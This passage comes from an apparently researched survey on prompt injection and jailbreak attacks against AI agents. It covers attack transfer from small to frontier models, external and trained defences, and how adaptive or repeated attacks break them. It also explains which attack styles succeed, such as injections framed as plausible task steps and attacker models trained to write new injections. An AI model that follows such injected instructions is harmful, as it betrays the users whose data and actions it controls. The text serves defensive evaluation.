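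Cases that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5 26.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% (9 out of 357) for cases that failed on DeepSeek-R1. A researcher who used DeepSeek-R1 to screen attacks for GPT-5 would have discarded more than half of the cases and kept 71 of the 80 that worked on GPT-5. A weak model can therefore be useful for screening even when most of the attacks that pass the screen then fail on the target.

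Some of this overlap has little to do with the wording of the attacks. Of the 80 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5, 77 used a button rather than a link, as did 191 of the 273 that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1. If the two sets of successful attacks were unrelated, they would share about 35 cases. If buttons and links each appeared in half of the cases, the models' shared weakness to buttons would alone raise this to about 47. The remaining 24 or so shared cases must have another cause, such as the wording or the particular website.

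Attacks transfer poorly from less capable models, but Llama 4 Maverick is the exception. It completed only 22% of the legitimate tasks, the fewest of any model, yet 56.7% of the attacks that worked on it also worked on GPT-5. Few attacks worked on Maverick, so the ones that also worked on GPT-5 made up a large share of the total. Korgul and colleagues link transfer to how robust the source model is, but a model can have a low attack success rate because it is incapable rather than robust.

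The same arithmetic probably explains part of the asymmetry in the Arena, although participants there developed attacks separately for each model instead of trying one fixed set on all of them. Many of the attacks that succeed against an easily hijacked model work only on easy targets, so the few that might work on Opus make up a small share of the total.

### Crude commands and plausible requests

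The count alone doesn't show what distinguishes the 202 cases that worked on DeepSeek-R1 but not on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues looked for such differences by reading successful injections from their own experiments. On Qwen3 4B, injections that made a generic claim of authority and told the agent to drop its task and do something else often worked on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored these and carried on with the user's task. The attacks that did work on GPT-5 made the harmful action look like a normal part of the document or a step that the user's task required.

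The asymmetry would make sense if plausible requests work on both kinds of model and crude commands work only on weak ones. That would also explain why developing attacks on a small model produces so little that is useful against a frontier agent. Once a crude command works, a person or an automated search has little reason to look for anything subtler. Dziemian and colleagues similarly suggest that attacks on robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies.

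The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. Hofer and colleagues didn't count how many injections were of each kind or systematically test both kinds on both models. The logs from *INFUSE* support their explanation, since GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a legitimate part of its task. But crude claims of authority are also the most familiar kind of attack, and frontier models have probably been trained on many examples. GPT-5 might resist them because of that training rather than because they are irrelevant to its task. If so, an unfamiliar attack could work without fitting the task, as imitated reasoning did in the file-leaking experiments on OpenAI's models.

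In a small experiment, Korgul and colleagues lightly reworded injections to refer to the user's task and tried 35 of them on each of two tasks. Average success across the six models rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food delivery task. Most of the gain came from models other than GPT-5, which clicked in one case out of 70 before the rewording and two afterwards. Fitting an attack to the task evidently helps against weaker models too, as the explanation requires, but this light edit made little difference to GPT-5.

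*Heads of Security* allows a cleaner comparison because its three source models share the same underlying model and differ only in their defences. Attacks developed against the version hardened with SecAlign generally transferred better than those developed against the ordinary version. They succeeded 75% of the time on gpt-oss-120b at its medium reasoning setting, compared with 24% for the ordinary version's attacks, and 43% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 11%. Attacks developed against the other hardened version did better than the ordinary version's on gpt-oss-120b (57%) but worse on GPT-4o (6%). Robustness in the source model seems to help, but the kind of robustness matters. Each figure comes from one run, so small differences mean little.

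### Evidence from jailbreaks

Jailbreaks follow a similar pattern. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks developed on Qwen3 8B produced a seriously harmful answer from gpt-oss-120b only 2% of the time. They succeeded 64% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B, so the target's larger size alone did not stop them.

The researchers also tested commercial models with the 40 attacks that had worked best on gpt-oss-120b. Of these, 70% worked on GPT-5, compared with 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A source model whose attacks transfer well to one frontier model can therefore be a poor guide to another, even when the attacks and scoring are the same.

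Attacks developed on strong models can also fail on small ones. In *The Trojan Example* (2025), jailbreaks developed on strong models such as GPT-4o transferred poorly to Llama 3 8B, with a success rate of 17% in one case. The small model usually didn't refuse, but it couldn't follow the complicated requests well enough to give a useful answer. Jailbreaks developed on Llama 3 8B were simpler, and 93% of them worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

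This reverses the pattern in the Arena, and the difference is consistent with the two conditions for a successful attack. Attacks that work on a robust model are usually ones that many models will obey, while attacks that work on an incapable model are usually easy to carry out. Small open models tend to be both easy to persuade and limited in ability, so attacks developed on them should transfer best to capable models with little resistance to injection, and worst to capable models trained to resist it.

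### An attacking skill that transfers

"Transfer" can also mean reusing a model that has learned to write attacks, rather than reusing an attack text. This seems to work much better against frontier agents. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against a series of targets ending with GPT-5.6 Terra. They then tested it, without further training, on six models it had not been trained against. It wrote new injections for each test case and had ten attempts at each.

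After training, the attacking model succeeded at least once in 47.3% of cases on GPT-6 Luna. On the other five models, the figure ranged from 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% on a version of DeepSeek V4. Before training, it had succeeded in no more than 0.2% of cases on any of the six. A standard static attack did no better on five of them and succeeded in 3.6% of cases on the sixth, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a defence against injection.

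The attacking model was a small open model with 4 billion parameters, so small models can be dangerous as attackers even when they are unreliable as stand-ins for frontier agents. But when the attacker had prepared only by practicing on a much weaker model, it succeeded in under 2% of cases on GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra, even after further training on the frontier model itself. It needed some successes to learn from during that training, and what it had learned on the weaker model led to almost none on the frontier model.

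Yin, Jin and colleagues qualify the Arena's results but don't contradict them. In both studies, success against a robust model led to success against others. The difference is that a fixed text may depend on details of the model it was developed against, while an attacker that can write a new text for each case has a better chance of finding one that works.

### What failed transfer says about safety

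A target's vulnerability depends on the best attack that someone could find, so any particular set of attacks gives only a lower bound:

vulnerability of the target ≥ success rate of the attacks tried

If borrowed attacks succeed 0% of the time, the lower bound is zero, which doesn't show how well a better attack would do. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, gradient-based attacks from open models succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-5. Universal attacks the team developed directly against GPT-5 with the search-based method succeeded in 4.7% of runs and broke 30% of the 80 task pairs within four attempts.

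Each attempt here must include all six tries of an injection, because four single tries with an average success rate of 4.7% could break at most 19% of the pairs. The attacker therefore had up to 24 tries at each pair. That may be realistic for someone who can send many emails, but less so for someone who gets one chance.

The universal attacks never succeeded in the travel environment, which the researchers had excluded when developing them. They broke 24 of the 60 pairs in the other environments, so an attacker who knew roughly what kind of work the agent did could break 40% of those pairs. Single-task attacks had almost the same success rate per run, 4.5%, but broke only about 14% of pairs because they succeeded repeatedly on the same few.

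Even a direct test on a frontier model can make it look almost immune if the attacker is weak. When the researchers used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write the universal attacks, the success rate on GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%.

GPT-5 also stopped many attacks by asking the user for more details instead of acting. This worked because the attacks usually relied on the agent acting on its own. Asking helps when a user is there to answer, but an agent running unattended might not have this protection, and a transfer rate would not show the difference.

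This study's comparison of borrowed and direct attacks on GPT-5 exaggerates the benefit of direct access, because the method changed along with the target, and search-based attacks were better than gradient-based ones on Qwen3 4B too. *Heads of Security* avoids this problem by using the same general method throughout. Attacks developed on gpt-oss-20b and its hardened versions worked on GPT-5.6 Luna at most 8% of the time across all its tests, while attacks developed on Luna itself worked 36% to 40% of the time. A static attack, tried at the medium setting, never worked.

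The gap is just as clear on AgentDojo's full set of 629 cases, where Yin, Jin and colleagues found that a standard static attack never succeeded on GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra. Their attackers, each trained against its target but not on AgentDojo, succeeded within ten attempts in 72.5% of cases on Luna and 29.9% on Terra. The static attack alone would have made the two models look equally safe.

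Transferred attacks can still help show which models are safer, provided they come from many sources. In the Arena, the models ranked in broadly the same order under transferred attacks as under direct attack, with the Claude models the most robust in both. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the easiest model to attack directly but followed 45% of the transferred attacks, fewer than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) or Amazon's Nova Premier (51%). However, this collection included attacks developed against every model in the competition. A set developed only on small open models would reveal little about how the most robust models rank, because nearly all of their scores would be close to zero.

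The organisers published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B that had worked on none of the ten closed models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes them as safe to release for that reason. However, the organisers tried each attack only once per model. An attack with an independent 5% chance of success on each closed model would fail on all ten about 60% of the time, so a few of the published attacks may work occasionally. The risk from reusing them unchanged is probably small, but the test didn't measure what an attacker might achieve by adapting them.

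## Do defences and explanations found on small models hold for frontier agents?

A defence is most likely to hold for a frontier agent if it relies little on the model's judgement. Ordinary software can enforce the same limits on any model, although a weaker model may get less work done under them. Defences trained into a small model, and explanations of what happens inside one, are much less certain to carry over. Many defences also did well at first because they were tested against weak attacks, and stronger attacks broke them on the same models.

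An attack succeeds only if the injection reaches the agent and the agent adopts the attacker's goal and executes it. Defences can interrupt any of these steps. Filters remove injections before the agent reads them, training makes the agent less likely to adopt the goal, and permissions and other outside limits make the goal harder to execute. These limits can block an action completely, so attacks that need it fail however easily the model is fooled. The attack success rate with such a defence on can therefore carry over from a small model to a large one, even though the size of the reduction depends on each model's success rate without the defence.

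### Limits enforced outside the model

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built such a limit from a type system, the rules a compiler uses to decide what a program may do with each piece of data. Their agent writes short programs in the language Scala instead of calling tools directly, and the compiler checks each program before it runs. The contents of a secret file are kept in a sealed wrapper. A program can transform them only with functions that cannot write to a file, contact a server or have any other side effect. If an injection causes the agent to write a program that sends the secret elsewhere, the compiler rejects the program. A separate, trusted model can summarise the secret, but the summary stays sealed and only the user can see it.

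Two models were tested on a software project containing passwords and confidential documents. Each model faced 120 combinations of a user task and an injection, plus 11 requests in which a malicious user asked for the secrets.

| Model | Wrapper | No leak, injections | No leak, malicious requests | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 100% | 81.8% | 83.3% |
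| MiniMax M2.5 | On | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Off | 97.5% | 27.3% | 88.3% |

With the wrapper on, neither model leaked anything. The injections were a weak test of this, because even with the wrapper off they caused no leaks from Sonnet and only three from MiniMax. The malicious requests were a harder test, causing two leaks from Sonnet and eight from MiniMax with the wrapper off. But the main reason to expect the same security with other models is that the compiler applies the same rules whichever model wrote the program. This guarantee depends on the compiler and the library of permitted operations being free of errors. A cheap stand-in can help find such errors.

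Utility still varies with the model. With the wrapper on, Sonnet completed 11 more of the 120 cases than MiniMax, and neither is a small model. The agent has to write Scala that passes a strict check, and on a customer service benchmark, three large open models had to retry between 0.3% and 7.9% of their programs. A 7-billion-parameter model might fail far more often, so a researcher who used one as a stand-in could wrongly conclude that the defence makes frontier agents useless.

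The guarantee also covers only what the rules forbid. It doesn't prevent wrong answers, leaks through a program's timing, or damage by an outside program the agent is allowed to start. When Odersky and colleagues moved AgentDojo's tasks to their system, one attack out of 1,926 counted as successful. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but also quoted reviews in which the attacker recommended another one. The rules allowed the agent to repeat public reviews, so only the model's judgement could have stopped the attack.

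### Permissions that a model proposes

External limits on an agent depend more on the model when a model helps to set them. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a permission system for coding agents. In CapScope, a model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the job will need. Ordinary code then freezes these permissions before the agent reads any file that could contain an injection. When the agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, it can pass on only some of the permissions. For example, a sub-agent that runs tests might not be allowed to change the program.

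Bouras and colleagues gave agents five small repair jobs, with injections in five kinds of places, and ran each combination three times. Without any limits, the agents carried out the injected action in 47 of 75 runs. One set of permissions for the whole job reduced this to 33, and CapScope reduced it to 3. The model was still easy to fool, since it attempted the injected action in 34 of the CapScope runs, but CapScope blocked most of those attempts.

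All three successful attacks were in a file of instructions that coding agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues suggest that the model may give a sub-agent broader permissions than it needs, or that the injection may influence how the model describes a subtask and so which permissions it requests. In two runs, the model left out a permission that the repair required, and the repair failed. All the runs used one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, so they can't show whether a frontier model would choose permissions better.

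Progent, another permission system, checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and can update during the task. Its developers tested it on GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, and reported attack success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2% under their own adaptive attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, repeated the test on part of AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as both the agent and the rule writer. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and was 2.6% under an adaptive attack aimed at the rule writer. The defended rates on the two models are therefore close.

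Progent reports that utility held up on GPT-4o, but on the 7B model the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with the defence in place. As with the type system, the security result seems to carry over better than the utility result.

Some of this apparent security came from the small model's own behaviour. No attack succeeded in the office workspace even without Progent, because the agent just answered the user's question. Even when asked directly, the agent could carry out only three of the six attacker goals in that workspace. Excluding the workspace, the average attack success rates are 38.7% with no defence, 6.4% with Progent and 4.0% under the adaptive attack. Narisetty and colleagues also suspect their adaptive attack was weak because wording meant to make the injection look harmless to the rule writer also made it less forceful to the agent.

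### Defences trained into the model

Training against injections, as in SecAlign and instruction hierarchy training, changes the model's own judgement. What the model learns may depend heavily on the attacks used in training. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the harmful action looked like a later step in a plausible task. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the tool the same. Successful attacks against Meta-SecAlign rose from 3 to 10.

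Their own defence, CoDeL, trains a model on attacks that change as it improves. Each round has two stages. First, a larger model, GLM-5.2, writes injections, and a search procedure favours those that beat the current defender and take longest to show their effect. Yang and colleagues measure this delay as

Λ = t_dev − t_inj

where t_inj is the step at which the agent receives the injection and t_dev is the step at which it first starts serving the attacker. Then the defender trains on the situations in which it failed, mixed with harmless tasks.

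In this second stage, the defender gains 2 points for recognising and refusing an injection and loses 8 for carrying it out. It also gains 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step. Refusing the injection while advancing the task therefore scores 3.2, while refusing it but wasting the step scores −0.5. This scoring discourages the model from becoming safe by refusing to do anything.

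Yang and colleagues compared CoDeL with nine other defences on two small models. The table shows some of their AgentDojo results. SecOPD is another training method. MELON reruns the task with the user's request hidden and compares the agent's actions across the two runs. PIGuard is a small classifier that screens text for injections.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen 2.5 7B | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Tasks completed without attack, Qwen | Tasks completed without attack, Llama |
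|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 18.9% | 63.2% | 72.7% |
| CoDeL | 4.2% | 5.1% | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.8% | 2.5% | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| SecOPD | 4.6% | 14.4% | 27.3% | 10.3% |
| MELON | 8.5% | 1.7% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.0% | 22.9% | 64.0% | 18.4% |

CoDeL was the only defence in the table that reduced attack success on both models and also raised utility. But the defences ranked differently on the two models. CoDeL had the lowest attack success rate on Qwen, while three other defences had lower rates than CoDeL on Llama, though agents using them completed far fewer tasks. SecOPD ranked second on Qwen and eighth on Llama. Across all ten defences, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.5. The rankings differ this much even though the models are almost the same size and were tested on the same benchmark, so a ranking from either one is weak evidence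 of how the defences would rank on a frontier agent.

Training against changing attacks seems to help. When Yang and colleagues trained a defender only on AgentDojo's original attacks, the attack success rate fell to zero during training, but the finished model still followed 9.7% of the test injections, more than twice CoDeL's rate.

Yang and colleagues tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so they say the effect of scale remains open. They suggest that larger models might detect sooner that they are drifting from the user's task, but might also be more likely to comply with plausible requests because they follow instructions better. One full run took about 14 hours on eight data-centre graphics cards, so a well-equipped laboratory could probably repeat the experiment on larger open models. Only the developer of a closed model can repeat it on that model, which will probably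 already have had some training against injection.

### Filters and the agents behind them

A filter is often a small model, and a company can put the same filter in front of a frontier agent. It will miss the same share of a given set of attacks as it did in the laboratory. But its effect on attack success can be very different, because that depends on which of the missed attacks the agent follows.

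Suppose a set of 100 attacks contains 90 crude commands and 10 plausible requests, and a filter catches every crude command but no plausible requests. A small agent that obeys 60% of each kind would follow 60 attacks without the filter and 6 with it. A frontier agent that ignores crude commands and obeys half of the plausible requests would follow 5 attacks either way. The filter cuts attack success by 90% on the small agent but doesn't reduce it on the frontier agent.

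How much a filter reduces task completion also depends on the agent. With PIGuard, Qwen 2.5 7B completed about as many tasks as before, while Llama 3.1 8B's completion rate fell from 72.7% to 18.4%. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the filter may also have blocked harmless text, and Llama may have been less able to complete tasks without it. A researcher who tested PIGuard only on Qwen would have concluded that it barely affects task completion.

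### Small models or weak attacks?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers, with plenty of computing power. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences change the agent's prompt: one marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95%.

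The early results could have looked good because the test models were unusual or because the attacks were poor. To separate these explanations, a researcher can change only the attack and keep the model and defence fixed. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) did this on 16 AgentDojo cases with Llama 3 8B. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) did it with GPT-4o-mini and other models. In the *AutoDojo* test, a language model repeatedly rewrites an injection, with no feedback except whether earlier versions worked.

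| Defence | Agent's model | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama 3 8B | 6.25% | 56.25% |
| Language model as detector | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 31.25% |
| Warning in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | 6.25% | 43.75% |
| PIGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% |

The model was the same in each comparison, so its size can't explain the rise. Weak attacks are enough to account for the early results. The Llama figures are rough, since each of the 16 cases counts for more than six percentage points, but the detector's rise from zero to five successes is unlikely to be chance.

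The choice of model can still make a weak attack harder to spot. The static attack worked on the undefended Llama agent in only one of 16 cases, so a defence had almost nothing to prevent. Static attacks also have low success rates on some current models, though for a different reason. In *AutoPI* (2026), they succeeded in 10.4% of AgentDojo cases on Qwen3.6 35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5, with no added defence on either. Replacing a small stand-in with a stronger model therefore doesn't fix a test that uses static attacks.

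Defences that constrain the agent's actions have done better so far. Ma and colleagues found five defences that kept the success rate of static attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent also held against their adaptive attacks. CoDeL did fairly well in Yang and colleagues' own test with AutoDojo, where attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time, about twice the static rate, compared with 18.9% for Meta-SecAlign. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user asked the agent to take whatever actions the content specified, such as doing whatever an email requests. Permission systems may also work less well on such tasks, because the actions the user will want can't be known in advance.

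The attacker's persistence also matters. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied direct injection, found that the strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed, so a test that stopped at 200 would have missed the failure. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Frontier models also fail under repeated attack. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent in which attack success rose from 4.7% on one attempt to 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which used teams of cooperating AI agents as attackers, found that even the most robust models were vulnerable.

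An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another trained defence, tested it against an attacker that learns from its successes, but the attacker had none and so couldn't learn. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against static attacks. A stronger attacker, or one that had first learned on an easier target, might have done better.

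### What happens inside small models

A language model processes text in layers (28 in Qwen 2.5 7B), and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. Yu and colleagues' classifier could use these numbers to distinguish commands that were instructions from commands that were just data. They also wanted to know at which layer this information affects the model's behaviour.

They used activation patching. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the weather and the other for a calculation, and ran the model on both. At the last token before the model chose a tool, they copied the internal state from the weather run into the calculation run, then let the model continue. If it now chose the weather tool, the copied state had changed its decision.

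To isolate the signal that separates instructions from data, they copied only one component of the state. They had already calculated a direction, d, from the difference between the average state for instructions and the average state for data. The edited state was

h′ = h + d dᵀ(h_D − h)

where h is the state in the calculation run, h_D is the state in the weather run, and d has length one. The edit replaces the part of h that lies along d and leaves the rest alone.

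This edit never changed the chosen tool at the layers Yu and colleagues tested up to layer 16. Between layers 18 and 22, it changed the tool in 82% to 98% of pairs, while copying everything except this component changed it in only 4% to 7%. In a related test, a classifier could identify instructions and data in tool outputs perfectly at layer 4. Yu and colleagues call the information "readable before actionable" because it could be read long before editing it had much effect on the model's choice.

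This doesn't prove that the model normally uses the signal to decide whom to obey, because both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests that differed in the tool they required. When Yu and colleagues tried to weaken the same signal during AgentDojo attacks in the Slack environment, attack success fell only from 34.6% to 33.8%. Using a direction calculated from Slack runs in which the agent had been hijacked or had resisted reduced it to 21.2%. Directions calculated for one source of text, such as Slack messages or the agent's stored memory, did little against attacks from another. So the explanation from the simple tests didn't fully carry over to realistic attacks on the same model, let alone to a larger one.

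The details also differed between small models. Copying the whole state began to have a large effect between layers 14 and 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and between layers 16 and 18 of 28 in Qwen. Llama needed its own direction for the Slack attacks, and a fixed direction didn't reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks on it (26.3% before and 27.4% after).

Attacks were also harder to stop on longer tasks. When Yu and colleagues edited a single position at layer 24 of Qwen, attacks succeeded in 25% of one-step runs but 84% of runs with three or more steps. Editing all the text that a tool had returned lowered the overall rate to 32%. Frontier agents often work for far more than three steps, so an edit that seems to control a small model in a short test might have little effect on them.

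Someone with access to a closed frontier model's weights would have to repeat the experiments before making the same claim about it. They would need to find where the model separates instructions from data, check that the separation isn't just a response to formatting, and show that changing the signal alters the model's actions more than random changes do. They would then have to repeat the test on long tasks and adaptive attacks. Models that reason at length before acting are harder to test this way, because the decision may form well before the last token, which is where Yu and colleagues looked.

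Researchers without that access could test whether the pattern holds in much larger open models from several families, ideally after predicting where it should appear. Finding it there would make it more plausible in a closed model but wouldn't establish it. On the closed model, they could only check whether its behaviour fits the explanation, and Chlenski and colleagues found that models agree more on answers than on the sentences that lead to them.

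## What do agent security benchmarks say about deployed agents?

A benchmark measures how an agent responds to particular attacks over a certain number of attempts, with or without its vendor's safeguards. Changing the attacks or the number of attempts can raise the attack success rate from a few percent to well over half. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a deployed agent is safe, and comparing a small open model with a frontier agent can mislead even on the same benchmark.

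### Why a fixed set of attacks ages

In 2024, injections from the InjecAgent benchmark hijacked GPT-4 between 24% and 47% of the time. When Li and colleagues ran 50 of its cases on 12 newer models in 2026, ten of the models resisted every one. They used the benchmark's stronger attack setting because most models scored close to zero on the ordinary one. The ten include Claude Opus 4.6 and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b, so their InjecAgent results no longer distinguish them. Zero successes in 50 cases is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 7%.

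Scores can fall like this without agents becoming much harder to attack. Once attacks are public, developers can train models on them and security companies can tune filters to catch them. PIGuard, for example, stopped the static attacks in Ma and colleagues' tests but not all of the adaptive ones. Old attacks may also rely on crude claims of authority, which newer models mostly ignore. Narisetty and colleagues argue that people treat static benchmark results as a measure of resistance to attackers, when they measure resistance to a known set of attacks.

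Benchmark ageing probably affects small open models less than commercial agents. A model downloaded in 2024 has had no further training, while a vendor's current model may have been trained on thousands of attacks like those in the benchmark. Part of the gap between their scores on an old benchmark may only reflect this difference in training.

CAISI's tests of January 2025 show how quickly new attacks can reverse a good result. An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks that raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. They wrote the attacks using a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on the rest. The attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team hadn't used to write them. The upgrade may still have improved the model's resistance,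 since attacks written for the older version might have succeeded even more often.

CAISI also spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios, so results from before and after the fixes aren't strictly comparable. It added attacker goals for risks that AgentDojo hadn't covered, such as running a malicious program and stealing large amounts of data. CAISI suggests looking at the success rate for each goal as well as the average, because an innocuous email to a stranger and running a malicious program count equally in an average. Running the malicious program was one of the goals that attackers often achieved.

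### An open model that no public attack hijacked

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on a much newer model. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2.

CAISI used a private benchmark, HijackEval, in which agents work with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For the static test, it took 31 public attacks and combined four attacker goals with the three kinds of data. For each model and combination, CAISI chose the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured its success on another set. Using the same scenarios for both would overstate success, because the best of 31 attacks will have done well partly by luck. None of the chosen attacks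 hijacked GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 looked perfectly secure against the public attacks. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. The system needed more rounds to break GLM-5.2 than to break the other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for the closed US models.

The ranking of the models is less certain than the contrast between the two kinds of attack. The automated search covered only one attacker goal and one kind of data, with five runs per model, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. CAISI also tested the US models with their vendors' safeguards on and the open models without any, as they would be if a company hosted them itself. That is a fair comparison for a company choosing between the two, but filters around the US models could account for some or all of their advantage.

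### What happens over many attempts

Narisetty and colleagues report attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 that rise from 4.7% on one attempt to 63.0% within a hundred, but they seem to have wrongly attributed these figures to tests of coding agents. The coding tests in Anthropic's system card for the model show rates of only 0.3% and 0.7% on one attempt, and 10.0% and 17.5% after 200. The figures probably come from the card's results on the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which use the same counts of 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Gray Swan built this benchmark from attacks in its public challenge that had worked on several models.

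If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success in every case, the success rate within k attempts would be

P(success within k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported rates are lower, so some cases must be much harder to break than others. The simplest model of this has a share w of cases that can be broken, each with chance q per attempt, and treats the rest as unbreakable:

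P(success within k) = w[1 − (1 − q)ᵏ]

Setting w to 63% and q to 7.5% reproduces the reported figures almost exactly.

| Attempts | Reported | Same chance in every case | 63% of cases breakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Three figures can't establish that the other 37% of cases are safe. In some of them, an attack may have a tiny chance of success on each attempt and would eventually succeed if repeated. The benchmark also uses a fixed collection of attacks, so these cases haven't been tested against everything an attacker might write.

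The number of attempts that matters depends on the attacker. Someone who can send a hundred emails to one person's agent cares about the chance that at least one succeeds. Someone who plants an injection on a popular web page gets one attempt at each of many agents, so the expected number of hijackings is the number of visits times the single-attempt success rate. At a rate of 0.3%, a million visits would produce about 3,000 hijackings.

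The measured gap in security between two models also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In Anthropic's coding tests with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before acting, a single attack attempt was about 60 times as likely to succeed on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as on Opus 4.5. After 200 attempts, the ratio fell to seven. A small open model that most attacks break on the first attempt could look hundreds of times less secure than a frontier agent in a single-attempt test, but only a few times less secure against a persistent attacker.

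### Coding, computer use and browsing

The table shows attack success rates from two of Anthropic's system cards. The attacks came from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks as it goes. In the computer-use tests, the model operates a graphical interface. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of the card Anthropic released in February 2026.

| Setting | Model | Extended thinking | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 200 attempts, safeguards on |
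|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.5 | On | 0.3% | 10.0% | – |
| Coding | Opus 4.5 | Off | 0.7% | 17.5% | – |
| Coding | Sonnet 4.5 | On | 17.7% | 70.0% | – |
| Coding | Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 29.9% | 87.5% | – |
| Computer use | Opus 4.5 | On | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.5 | Off | 0.7% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 4.5 | On | 14.2% | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 28.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% |
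| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | On | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The computer use test was too small to show whether safeguards made Sonnet 4.5 less secure, though its attack success rate at 200 attempts was 92.9% with them and 85.7% without. Every 200-attempt figure for computer use is a multiple of 1/14, so there were probably only 14 scenarios. Sonnet's rise would then come from a single scenario, and the fall for Opus 4.6 would be from 11 scenarios to 8. The coding figures are consistent with 40 scenarios.

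Extended thinking roughly halved the single-attempt attack success rate against Sonnet in computer use and lowered it by about 40% in coding. Reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2 less in the Arena reruns. After 200 attempts in computer use, extended thinking made no difference to Sonnet, so an attacker with enough tries could apparently overcome any protection it gave there.

The setting mattered even more for Opus 4.6. In coding, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, while in computer use, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. A model's good score in coding is therefore a poor guide to its security when it operates a desktop. Opus 4.6 appears less secure than Opus 4.5 in computer use, but it may have faced a harder test. After Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack, Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger ones.

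Anthropic tested browsing with its own adaptive attacker, with 100 attempts in each environment. It measured successes as a share of the attacks each agent encountered, so an agent did not score better by never reaching the injection.

| Model | No safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
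| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

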